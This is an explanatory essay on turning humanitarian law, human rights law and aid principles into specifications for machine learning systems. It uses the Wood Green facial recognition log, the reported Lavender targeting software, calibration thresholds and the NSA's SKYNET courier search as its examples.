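# Specifying ethical constraints for machine learning used in security and humanitarian decisions

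## The systems, the decisions and the rules that apply

Armed forces, police, border agencies and aid organisations use machine learning to help decide whom to attack, search, admit or assist. Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build software that recognises tanks or forged passports, developers collect thousands of examples and run a program that adjusts a mathematical function until its answers fit them. Engineers call this function a model.

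Law and professional ethics already govern the decisions that these models feed into, and both rely on ordinary language. The law of war protects "civilians", human rights law permits force only when it is "absolutely necessary", and aid agencies promise to help those most in need. Sensors cannot directly detect civilian status, necessity or need, so somebody has to write a specification before software can apply these rules. A specification states exactly what the system must, may and must not do, in a form that engineers can build and testers can check. Much of the dispute in this field is about how much of the original meaning a specification preserves, and who should decide the cases where meaning is lost.

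### From data to action

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, logs its use of live facial recognition in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lets readers follow one kind of output from start to finish. On 18 March 2026, officers ran cameras on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, for five and a quarter hours.

Long before that day, developers of face recognition software gather training examples, which are photographs labelled with the person's identity. They use them to train a model that turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person yield similar lists. The police then load a watchlist, which at Wood Green held 17,338 entries. As people walk past, the software compares each face with the watchlist and scores how closely they match. An estimated 31,360 faces went by, making about 540 million possible pairs, nearly all of them pairs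 of different people.

The police had set the threshold, the score at or above which an output leads to action, at 0.64. Twenty-two matches reached it and produced alerts. An alert is a recommendation, in that it suggests to an officer that a passer-by is a particular person on the list. Officers then decided what to do. They made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on the remaining eleven alerts. By the force's own count only two alerts were false, so at least nine of those eleven concerned people whom the software had matched correctly. Even when a match is correct, an officer still has to decide whether the person's identity is a reason to act.

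The two false alerts were false positives, cases wrongly flagged. The police give the day's false alert rate as 0.006 percent, which is two divided by all the faces seen. The rate among the 22 alerts is 9 percent. The first figure matters to somebody deciding whether to walk down the High Road, and the second to the officer who has just received an alert and the person about to be stopped. Neither rate can be inferred from the threshold of 0.64, which is a point on the software's similarity scale and does not mean a 64 percent chance of being right.

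The false alert rate per face scanned can be very low even when every alert is wrong, as in a trial at London railway stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group opposed to such surveillance, reports British Transport Police figures of more than 330,000 faces scanned, one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was therefore about 0.0003 percent per face. The Metropolitan Police claimed the same rate, over more than three million faces, in a report covered by the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Yet the only alert at the stations was wrong, while most deployments in the Metropolitan Police log show no false alerts, probably because far fewer people on the watchlist walked through the stations. The error rate per person scanned is therefore little help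 in judging how far to trust an alert unless one also knows how common wanted people are among those scanned.

False negatives, here people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, are harder to count. The log does not record them, and street use alone could not identify them because nobody knows who they were. Counting them requires a test in which the organisers place people they know to be on the watchlist in the crowd.

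### Advice to a person, or a weapon that selects its own target

The software at Wood Green is a decision-support system, meaning it informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. Armed forces use similar tools for more serious decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral body that states have mandated through the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people in armed conflict. According to its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, these systems combine sources such as satellite images, social media and phone signals, and return analyses, recommendations or predictions about whom to attack or detain. In some states, commanders already use a computerised estimate of civilian casualties to help judge whether an attack is lawful.

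At a border, the equivalent might be a model that scores visa applications for risk and refers high-scoring applicants to an officer for closer questioning. In aid work, the ICRC has expressed interest in using facial recognition to reunite families separated by conflict (*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, 2019). A false match could mean that a family receives news about a stranger instead of their relative.

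An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". Close-in defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles can work this way, and mines are the crudest form. Many of these weapons contain no machine learning. Armed forces have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene, though the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

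A target profile is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. Phone use can serve as a proxy for poverty. Proxies are more reliable for some targets than for others. A warship is by its nature a military objective, meaning a lawful target, and it will still be one an hour after a commander activates the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts the warship with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus has the same shape and heat on both trips, so a profile based on those features could not distinguish them.

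An officer who uses decision support can examine a particular proposed target, but the user of an autonomous weapon approves in advance every strike it might make, without knowing which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge the lawfulness of all possible strikes when the weapon is activated, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It acknowledges that this conclusion depends on the contested legal question of when an "attack" begins and whether a series of strikes counts as one attack or several.

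Both kinds of system can use the same recognition software, but only one has a person decide whether to use force after the software produces its output. This difference shrinks when the person approves whatever appears on the screen, so human control requires separate measures.

### Three sets of rules

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how parties conduct an armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded or sick to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution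 requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing a different weapon or time of attack.

Human rights law governs how a state treats people under its authority, in peacetime and, alongside the law of war, during conflict. In policing and at borders, its central tests are necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. A measure fails the necessity test if a milder one would have worked. According to the ICRC's summary, the state may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in a proportionate way. Officials must not treat people worse because of characteristics such as ethnicity, sex or religion without an objective justification. A rule that is neutral in its wording can also be discriminatory if it falls more heavily on one group.

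"Proportionality" means different things in these two bodies of law because they start from different assumptions about the person targeted. In war, an enemy combatant is in general a lawful target by status, even when asleep in barracks, so the test compares expected harm to civilians with military advantage and does not count the combatant's death. Under human rights law everyone has the right to life, including an armed robber. Police must weigh the harm to the robber against the danger he poses at that moment, and they may not shoot him in his sleep if they could arrest him. The human rights test also applies to much more than the use of force. At Wood Green, the question is whether the arrests justified scanning some 31,000 people, nearly all of whom the police had no reason to look for.

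A casualty estimate built for the wartime test therefore leaves out the harm that must be weighed under the policing test. This matters because equipment moves between the two settings. The ICRC warns that weapons designed to select people on the battlefield may end up in law enforcement, where their use would probably breach human rights law.

Aid organisations work under a third set of commitments, the humanitarian principles. Humanity means that the purpose of the work is to relieve suffering and protect life and dignity wherever people need it. Impartiality means helping according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases, with no distinction by nationality, religion or politics. Neutrality means taking no side in the hostilities or the controversies behind them, and independence means keeping decisions free of others' political, military or economic aims. Impartiality seems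 the easiest of the four to compute, since a model could rank people by need. Neutrality and independence have more to do with where the data come from and who else can see them. A ranking that closely follows need can still compromise an agency's neutrality or independence if one of the warring parties supplied the register of names or can demand a copy.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC does not oppose new military technology in itself. Its basic concern in the 2019 paper is that people will lose control over decisions that kill, injure or imprison. The rules of war apply to people, who must make the judgements and answer for them, and the ICRC holds that nobody can transfer this responsibility to software. It also warned that a model trained on images does not understand what they depict and can make mistakes that no person would, as when researchers fooled an image classifier into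 labelling a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. War makes such failures more likely, since each side tries to deceive the other and good data are scarce. The ICRC pointed out in 2025 that armies also change their behaviour once fighting starts, so data gathered beforehand may no longer describe them.

In its *Frequently asked questions* (June 2026), the ICRC holds that existing humanitarian law applies in full to AI in warfare. Careful use of decision-support tools may help forces comply, for example by gathering information about where civilians are or by suggesting a weapon that would harm fewer of them. However, these tools cannot make an unlawful targeting policy lawful, and in the ICRC's view they would only reproduce its unlawful effects faster and on a larger scale.

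The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons combines a reading of existing law with a request for new law. It reads existing law as already forbidding weapons so opaque that users cannot understand, predict and explain their effects, because nobody can reliably direct such a weapon at a lawful target. It is more guarded about how existing law applies to weapons that select people as targets. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it asks states for a new and explicit ban. The ICRC's readings are influential but do not bind governments. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

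### Where a criterion can enter a system

Engineers usually give a system an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise. (This is unrelated to a "military objective" in the law of war.) A constraint is a condition that an output must meet whatever else it achieves. Suppose a planning tool scores options by military benefit and subtracts five points for each clinic put at risk. An option worth eight points that endangers one clinic scores three, so it ranks above a safe option worth two. If the tool instead has a constraint against endangering clinics, it rejects the first option whatever its score. In symbols, the first design maximises B − λH, where B is benefit, H is harm and λ is the penalty for each unit of harm. The second maximises B subject to H ≤ h, where h is the most harm allowed, whatever the benefit.

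The ban on attacking civilians has the form of a constraint. The proportionality rule also prohibits some attacks, but it sets no fixed limit h on civilian harm, because how much harm is excessive depends on the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions is closer to an objective, because attackers must reduce civilian harm as far as feasible, even when the expected harm is not excessive.

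A criterion can enter a system through its data, its decision rule or the procedure around it. At Wood Green, the data were the training photographs and the watchlist, the decision rule was the setting of 0.64, and the procedure was for officers to decide what to do about each alert. The rule that protects hospitals in war can also enter in any of these ways. Annotators can mark hospitals in the training images so that the model estimates how likely a building is to be a hospital. Developers can block every strike recommendation against a building on a list of known hospitals, whatever its score. Or commanders can require an officer to check recent information about the building before approving a strike.

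These measures fail in different circumstances. A model may miss a hospital that looks unlike the ones in its training images. A list will omit a clinic that doctors opened yesterday in a school basement. An officer with only a minute for each target may approve without checking. A hospital can also lose its legal protection if a party uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but generally only after a warning has been ignored. Neither an image label nor a list entry shows whether anyone gave that warning, though an officer with enough time and someone to ask can find out.

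## Turning legal and moral concepts into data labels

Annotators label training examples with bare tags such as "hospital", "tank" or "surrendering". Training uses neither the Geneva Conventions nor the annotators' reasons for choosing a tag, so the model learns nothing about what the tags mean beyond their statistical link to measurements.

Let x be what the sensors record about a person, y the label an annotator would give, and z the person's actual legal status. Training estimates P(y | x), the probability of the label given x, but a commander needs P(z | x), the probability of the legal status given x. The two can differ wherever annotators get the status wrong. Ordinary testing will not reveal the difference, because testers usually compare the model's outputs with more labels from the same source. If annotators always tag traffic police as fighters, a model that does the same will pass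 the test.

### From a rule to a learned pattern

The law protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A camera cannot record an intention, so developers have to choose visible indicators such as raised hands, a white cloth or a rifle on the ground. Labels based on these indicators miss fighters who signal surrender in some other way and wrongly include people who raise their arms for another reason, such as waving to a friend.

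*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected symbols, surrender and people too badly hurt to fight as a range of problems from easy to difficult. It demonstrates an easy one, using a standard object detector to pick out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Red crosses are designed to be recognised. But the detector establishes only that the emblem is present, which does not prove that a tent or truck is being used for medical work. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan have used ambulances as car bombs.

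Developers then write instructions telling annotators how to apply the label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes instructions for sorting reports of violence in Pakistan. One label covers violence that state forces initiate against armed non-state groups. Drone attacks go in a separate category, and a counterexample excludes a report in which gunmen fired first and a policeman fired back. Rules like these help annotators agree. But the example given for the label is a sentence saying that the army had killed four more "militants", and the annotator has to take that word on trust. The label would still be correct under the instructions if one of the four was a farmer.

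Annotators are also limited to the examples that somebody has collected. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility in military teams that use AI, notes that databases of military objects are far smaller than those of everyday things such as dogs. Footage of real surrenders filmed from a drone is presumably scarcer still, so a developer might hire actors to stage them. The model may then learn to associate surrender with daylight, an absence of smoke, and slow walking. Nobody chose those indicators, and a test on more footage of the same actors would not expose them.

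Developers turn moral concepts into labels through the same steps, but with less law to guide them. An aid agency that wants to find "vulnerable" households might take its labels from caseworkers' opinions, a survey of spending, or its own records of whom it has helped. Each source produces a different model. If the agency uses its own records, households that no caseworker visited are labelled not vulnerable, and the model learns to exclude them again.

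### The test for direct participation in hostilities

The hardest label in targeting is probably "taking a direct part in hostilities". Civilians lose their protection while they do so, but the treaties do not define the phrase. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes three conditions, all of which an act must meet to qualify.

The act must be likely to cause enough harm, either by damaging a party's military operations or capacity, or by killing or injuring people, or destroying objects, that the law protects. The act need not be violent. Tapping the phones of the enemy's high command would count, and so would clearing its mines. Refusing to act as an informer would not count. Putting up a roadblock or cutting off a town's electricity would count only if it had adverse military effects.

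The act must also cause the harm directly, which the ICRC interprets as in one causal step. Building up an army's capacity to fight, for example by financing it or making its ammunition, is too remote. Because modern operations involve many people, an act also qualifies if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) stresses that this is not a "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the act. Weapons production may be indispensable to an attack and still be indirect, while a lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the others could have managed without him. Planting a roadside bomb meets the test, but smuggling its components does not.

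Finally, the act must have a belligerent nexus, meaning that it must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A man who steals an army truck to sell it may weaken the army as much as one who steals it for the rebels, but only the second theft has a belligerent nexus.

Members of organised armed groups are treated differently. In the ICRC's view, those whose continuing function is to fight can be attacked for as long as they have that function, even at home. The ICRC declined to extend this to civilians who join the fighting now and then. It thought forces could not reliably establish whether someone not currently fighting had fought persistently in the past and meant to do so again, and that attacks based on such judgments would inevitably hit civilians by mistake. A model that infers a person's role from old phone records relies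 on a similar guess.

### Why the test resists labelling

Sensor data lacks much of the information needed to apply the test. Video of the two truck thieves would look identical. A lorry carrying shells to a depot may also look identical to one carrying them to a gun crew in the middle of an attack, yet only the second driver is likely to be taking a direct part in hostilities. The difference is a plan that the driver shares with other people. Intercepted messages might reveal it, and more sensors help, but only where the plan leaves a trace that somebody can collect and interpret.

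The word "direct" is open-ended by design, so more sensors would not settle its meaning. The official commentary on the treaty, which the ICRC quotes, explains that limiting participation to combat would be too narrow and extending it to the whole war effort too broad, because in modern war the entire population contributes in some way. The drafters left the cases in between to judgement. The "one causal step" test makes fewer cases unclear but does not specify how to count steps. The training program needs a label for every example, so whoever writes the annotators' instructions has to decide questions that the drafters left open.

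Competent lawyers would disagree about whether some civilians are participating directly in hostilities. The experts whom the ICRC consulted generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some doubted whether this could hold for the nuclear physicists of the Second World War. States also differ. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's test with the approach of the US Department of Defense in its *Law of War Manual*. Suppose three lawyers label a case and two of them say "participating". Many datasets would store only the majority answer, and the model would train on it as if the lawyers had agreed. Developers can store the two-to-one split instead, which is more honest. However, if the split reflects two schools of legal thought, hiring more annotators will only measure how common each school is among annotators.

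Labels also go out of date. A civilian who spots targets for artillery in the morning and then goes home to his shop has regained his protection by the afternoon, but the morning's label stays in the database. New technology can also create cases that the categories handle badly. Saito and colleagues imagine a civilian hacker who gives an autonomous attack system a broad goal and walks away, leaving the software to choose how to pursue it. The harm is many steps removed from anything the hacker did, and there are no other human participants whose conduct could link him to it. They argue that the existing test would class him as an indirect participant, like a weapons manufacturer, which they think defeats the test's purpose. Adding more labels from older cases would not settle how a model should classify him.

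In all these uncertain cases, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting, requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian. A classifier whose only outputs are "civilian" and "fighter" cannot express doubt, so developers would have to add an output such as "not established" and treat it as "civilian". They could trigger it whenever the score fell below a cut-off, though choosing that cut-off is a separate problem. Even a high score does not remove doubt, because it may mean only that a person resembles the labelled fighters in the few respects that the system records. An analyst may know, for example, that the phone changed hands last week, but the score cannot reflect this unless somebody enters it.

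### Lavender

The best-known dispute over such labels concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published jointly with its sister publication, Local Call, on 3 April 2024. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI targeting. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

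According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on the rating the army required, and one officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days when targets ran short they attacked at a lower threshold.

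Lavender reportedly learned from data on known operatives and then looked for similar people in the wider population. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls this method positive-unlabeled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with him and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, his co-author on a paper about Lavender. In this kind of learning, some examples have a positive label, here "militant", and the rest, a mix of civilians and undiscovered militants, have no label. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often the model wrongly flags a civilian. They have to estimate it from assumptions about how many militants are in the unlabelled group, or check a sample by hand.

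The positive labels were disputed. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. He feared that a model trained on their communications would pick out other people with civilian communication patterns. Officers reported that the system did sometimes mistakenly flag police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

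Nobody has published the full list of Lavender's inputs. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender, and suggests indicators such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Human Rights Watch (2024), objects that people in a devastated territory also change phones and addresses because they have fled their homes. Suppose, for illustration, that before a war 60 percent of militants and 2 percent of other residents change phones within six months. Militants are then 30 times as likely to change phones. If displacement raises the rate among other residents to 40 percent, militants are only 1.5 times as likely to do so, and a model trained on the prewar data will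 give the indicator far too much weight.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found the system 90 percent accurate. The army then authorised its general use. A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, assuming the rate held at every threshold, but lowering the threshold would normally raise the error rate. The checkers' definition of a correct result matters more than sampling error, which would be only about three and a half percentage points either way with 300 cases. +972 Magazine reports that they checked "affiliation with Hamas", a wider category than membership of its military wing. If they used the loose definition from the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, and the share of marked people whom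 the law protected would have been higher than 10 percent.

The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the remaining human check was to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. B. said it took about 20 seconds. Such a check can detect that a phone has passed to a man's wife, but not that it has passed to his brother.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military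 advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

Part of the disagreement is about practice, and there both sides could be right, since an army can have a directive that officers under pressure do not follow. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of how such software worked, though he did not name Lavender or mention 20-second reviews. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large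 scale.

Woodcock and Rehak argue that software of this kind leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The IDF's legal position is that members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, are lawful targets, as are people who directly participate in hostilities. Working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself put civil defence workers in either category, so if the source is right about the training data, the label was too broad even under the IDF's own legal position.

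### Soldiers and officials rely on indicators too

Defenders of these systems can reply that people cannot see intentions either. A sentry infers surrender from raised hands, an analyst infers membership from phone calls, and both can make terrible mistakes. Devitt and colleagues give the example of the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, and some remembered a military transponder signal, but the ship's instruments had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft and a civilian signal. B. made a similar argument about Gaza, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

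The reply shows that using indicators is not itself the fault. If it were, no soldier could lawfully identify a target. But people can do things with an indicator that a trained model does not do on its own. An analyst who sees that a man has changed phones three times can ask why, learn that his street was bombed, and stop treating the phones as suspicious. She can look for a kind of evidence that nobody thought to collect, or decide that the case fits none of her categories. She can also explain her reasons to a superior, who may find a flaw in them.

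An error in training data can also affect more people than an individual's misjudgment. A sentry who misreads a gesture endangers the person in front of him, and the next sentry may read it correctly. When a team wrongly includes civil defence workers in the training data, the mistake affects the rating of every resident. The model rates even people who have done nothing to attract attention, whereas a soldier or analyst has traditionally started from an incident or report. However, a consistent error is easier to find and correct than thousands of individual ones, provided somebody compares the outputs with independently established facts.

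The comparison between people and the software therefore depends on what the people are allowed to do. An analyst with an afternoon and access to the raw intelligence has all of these advantages over the software, but an officer who has 20 seconds to listen for a male voice has none of them and adds little to the model's use of indicators.

### Deriving requirements with lawyers and engineers

If the meaning of a label is partly a legal decision, lawyers need to take part before the data are collected. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes one way to do this for systems that defend against drones. The team first identifies a capability gap, something that current equipment cannot do, such as spotting small drones that fly low against a cluttered background. The team then writes a scenario in which the new software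 would fill the gap, specifying the weather, the terrain, the kind of conflict and the legal basis for using force. Lawyers and engineers go through the scenario together, looking for points where the software could unintentionally undermine legal principles. They turn what they find into requirements, and the last step is to make these binding through procurement rules, standards or policy.

Two invented cases show what the method can find. In one, a start-up wins a police contract with a radar model that performs well in towns and in the country. The start-up does not mention that all the drones in its training data had fixed wings. At a public event, attackers use a drone with rotors, and the system misses it. The label "drone" had come to mean "fixed-wing drone", and the accuracy figure did not reflect this.

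The other case concerns a military contract that requires at least 85 percent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear, dry weather, an employee manipulates the data to reach the target, and the firm cites trade secrets when the army later asks how it designed its study. During an attack, a hailstorm makes the system trigger too early, and the defenders lose their base. Janssens and Middeldorp conclude that a high accuracy requirement gives suppliers a reason to manipulate the measurement. They propose that the buyer require preregistration, in which the developer records the study's design, including the choice of data and later updates, so that others can challenge the result. Preregistration would probably have exposed the missing rotor drones. A buyer would also want to run its own tests on data the supplier had never seen, to guard against a dishonest employee.

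They also argue against simply requiring a machine learning component to "distinguish civilian from military objects", because distinction depends on context and a component that passed such a test would give a false sense of compliance. This is persuasive for a radar that only detects drones, since the decision to shoot comes later. But if developers postpone the question for each component, they may never ask it about the whole system. The method also assumes that the use of force is legitimate and is intended to prevent legal departments from halting innovation, so a team using it is unlikely to conclude that the system should not be built.

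The Australian method pays more attention to who is responsible for each decision. It came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants proposed statements about what military AI ought or ought not to do and attached evidence for and against them on an online platform. The organisers grouped the results under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The resulting report, by Devitt and colleagues, does not represent official policy.

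They then drew up three tools. The first is a checklist in which developers describe the military context, the decisions that the software supports, how it works with its operators, and which ethical framework they are using. The checklist also prompts them to involve subject experts and carry out suitable testing. The second is a risk matrix that lists each activity with its ethical risk, the planned response, a timeline and the person responsible. The third, for larger projects whose risk exceeds a set level, is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, in which the contractor explains how the software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements. The government also uses this plan in its legal review of new weapons.

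In a matrix for the surrender detector, one row might cover the collection and labelling of footage. The risk would be that wounded fighters who cannot raise their hands go unrecognised. The response might be to have a military lawyer and a medic revise the instructions before annotators start work, and the row would name an officer who must confirm the revision. The matrix would not specify what the instructions should say. Devitt and colleagues accept that developers can build legal compliance into software only where the law is clear enough to encode, and that in practice it is often unclear even to people.

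## Setting the confidence at which a system may act

The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt triggers the rule. An officer can decide this case by case, whereas software needs a numerical threshold. Whoever chooses the threshold also decides how many wrongful attacks, arrests or refusals to accept to avoid missing one real target.

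### From two costs to one number

Let p be the probability that a person is a target, C1 the cost of a false positive and C2 the cost of a false negative. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C1. If it holds back, the expected cost is pC2. Acting is no worse than holding back when (1 − p)C1 ≤ pC2, which rearranges to

p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, which is the example in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. An aid agency that thought it four times as bad to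 miss a hungry household as to feed one that could have managed without help would have a threshold of 0.2.

Conversely, any threshold t on a probability implies that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. An engineer who leaves a targeting system at the usual default of 0.5 therefore treats killing a civilian as no worse than letting a fighter escape, whether or not she means to. If Israeli officers did lower Lavender's threshold on days when targets ran short, they gave less weight to civilian deaths relative to escaped fighters on those days, although a shortage of targets does not make a civilian's death any less bad.

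The harm from an error depends on what happens after the system flags someone. A border model's score might justify opening a suitcase but not refusing entry, so a single model may need several thresholds.

### Who may set the ratio

No treaty specifies how confident a system must be before it acts. Engineers often choose the threshold because the software will not run without one, but they have no special knowledge of what a life is worth. A commander knows the tactical situation but is also under pressure to produce results. A government can set the threshold in advance and answer for it publicly, though it cannot foresee every case. In war, all of them have the same conflict of interest, because false positives mostly harm people living where the attacks take place, who have no say in the threshold, while false negatives mostly harm the attacking force and the people it defends.

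Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, argues that people lose control over moral decisions when they delegate value judgements to machines. He wants the public whom these systems are supposed to protect to help legitimise the systems' tasks, which requires the state to be open about what those tasks are. On this view an accountable official should set the ratio and publish it. But that public does not include foreigners living under the drones, so its approval would not remove the conflict of interest. Even a well-chosen ratio would not satisfy Robbins, because he thinks opaque models should not produce outputs that amount to moral judgements at all, such as whom to detain or shoot.

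The rule also lets a large enough military benefit justify almost any risk of error. If missing a target is nine times worse than attacking a civilian, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the system may attack people who are nine times as likely to be civilians as fighters, which is incompatible with a presumption of civilian status. Anyone who regards the ban on attacking civilians as a constraint would therefore add a minimum threshold that no military benefit can lower. Some designs for armed robots do this by blocking fire below a set level of certainty.

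### Whether the score is a probability

The rule requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning that stated confidence matches observed frequency. Many models produce scores that only rank cases from least to most suspicious, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost threshold does not apply to such scores. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a model is calibrated, someone who sees only its score can do no better than to apply the cost threshold to it.

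Suppose an army attacks when a system's confidence score reaches 0.99, because it considers a wrongful attack 99 times worse than a missed target. If cases with that score are correct only 90 percent of the time, ten in every hundred attacks at that score are wrong. Those attacks would be justified only if a wrongful attack were no more than nine times worse than a missed target, so the army is in effect using a ratio of nine instead of the 99 it intended.

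To measure calibration, testers sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, caution that this figure depends on how testers draw the bins and is sensitive to small test sets. Because it is an average, it can also be low despite a large gap in the few cases near the threshold, if there are thousands of easy cases. Testers need about 300 cases in that range with no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the error rate there is below 1 percent. In wartime, they would find it hard to establish the true status of 300 people whom a system had marked for attack.

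Developers can correct a miscalibrated model after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, which developers choose using data held back from training so that the scores better match observed frequencies. However, the corrected score is still only the probability of a label, and annotators may have applied that label too loosely.

### When real targets are rare

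Suppose a security service screens one million people, of whom 1,000 are true targets. Its software detects 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 950 targets and 9,990 other people, so under 9 percent of those flagged are targets. In symbols, if π is the share of targets in the population, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

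dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the developers had tested the same software on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other people. It would have flagged 950 targets and ten others, so 99 percent of its flags would have been correct. Both results accurately describe the same software. A model calibrated on the balanced test set would give badly inflated scores in the full population, where targets are rare, unless developers adjusted the scores for that rarity.

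For 99 percent of flags to be correct in the full population, the software could wrongly flag at most nine of the 999,000 people who are not targets. Screening fewer people is usually easier. If other intelligence narrows the search to 10,000 people who still include all 1,000 targets, the same software flags 950 targets and 90 others, and 91 percent of its flags are correct. A second check with the same error rates would help about as much, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would then reduce the original 10,940 flags to roughly 900 targets and 100 others. Two models that rely on phone records, however, are likely to flag the same innocent people.

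### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a much harder version of this problem in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The slides describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million "selectors", meaning identifiers of mobile phones and their SIM cards. The software analysed 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones.

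The analysts had seven selectors from known couriers. They left out each in turn, trained a model on the rest, and checked whether it could distinguish the missing one from random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were not targets. Their first method compared each selector with an average of the known couriers. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the random selectors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 percent. Adding selectors from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data reduced it to 0.008 percent.

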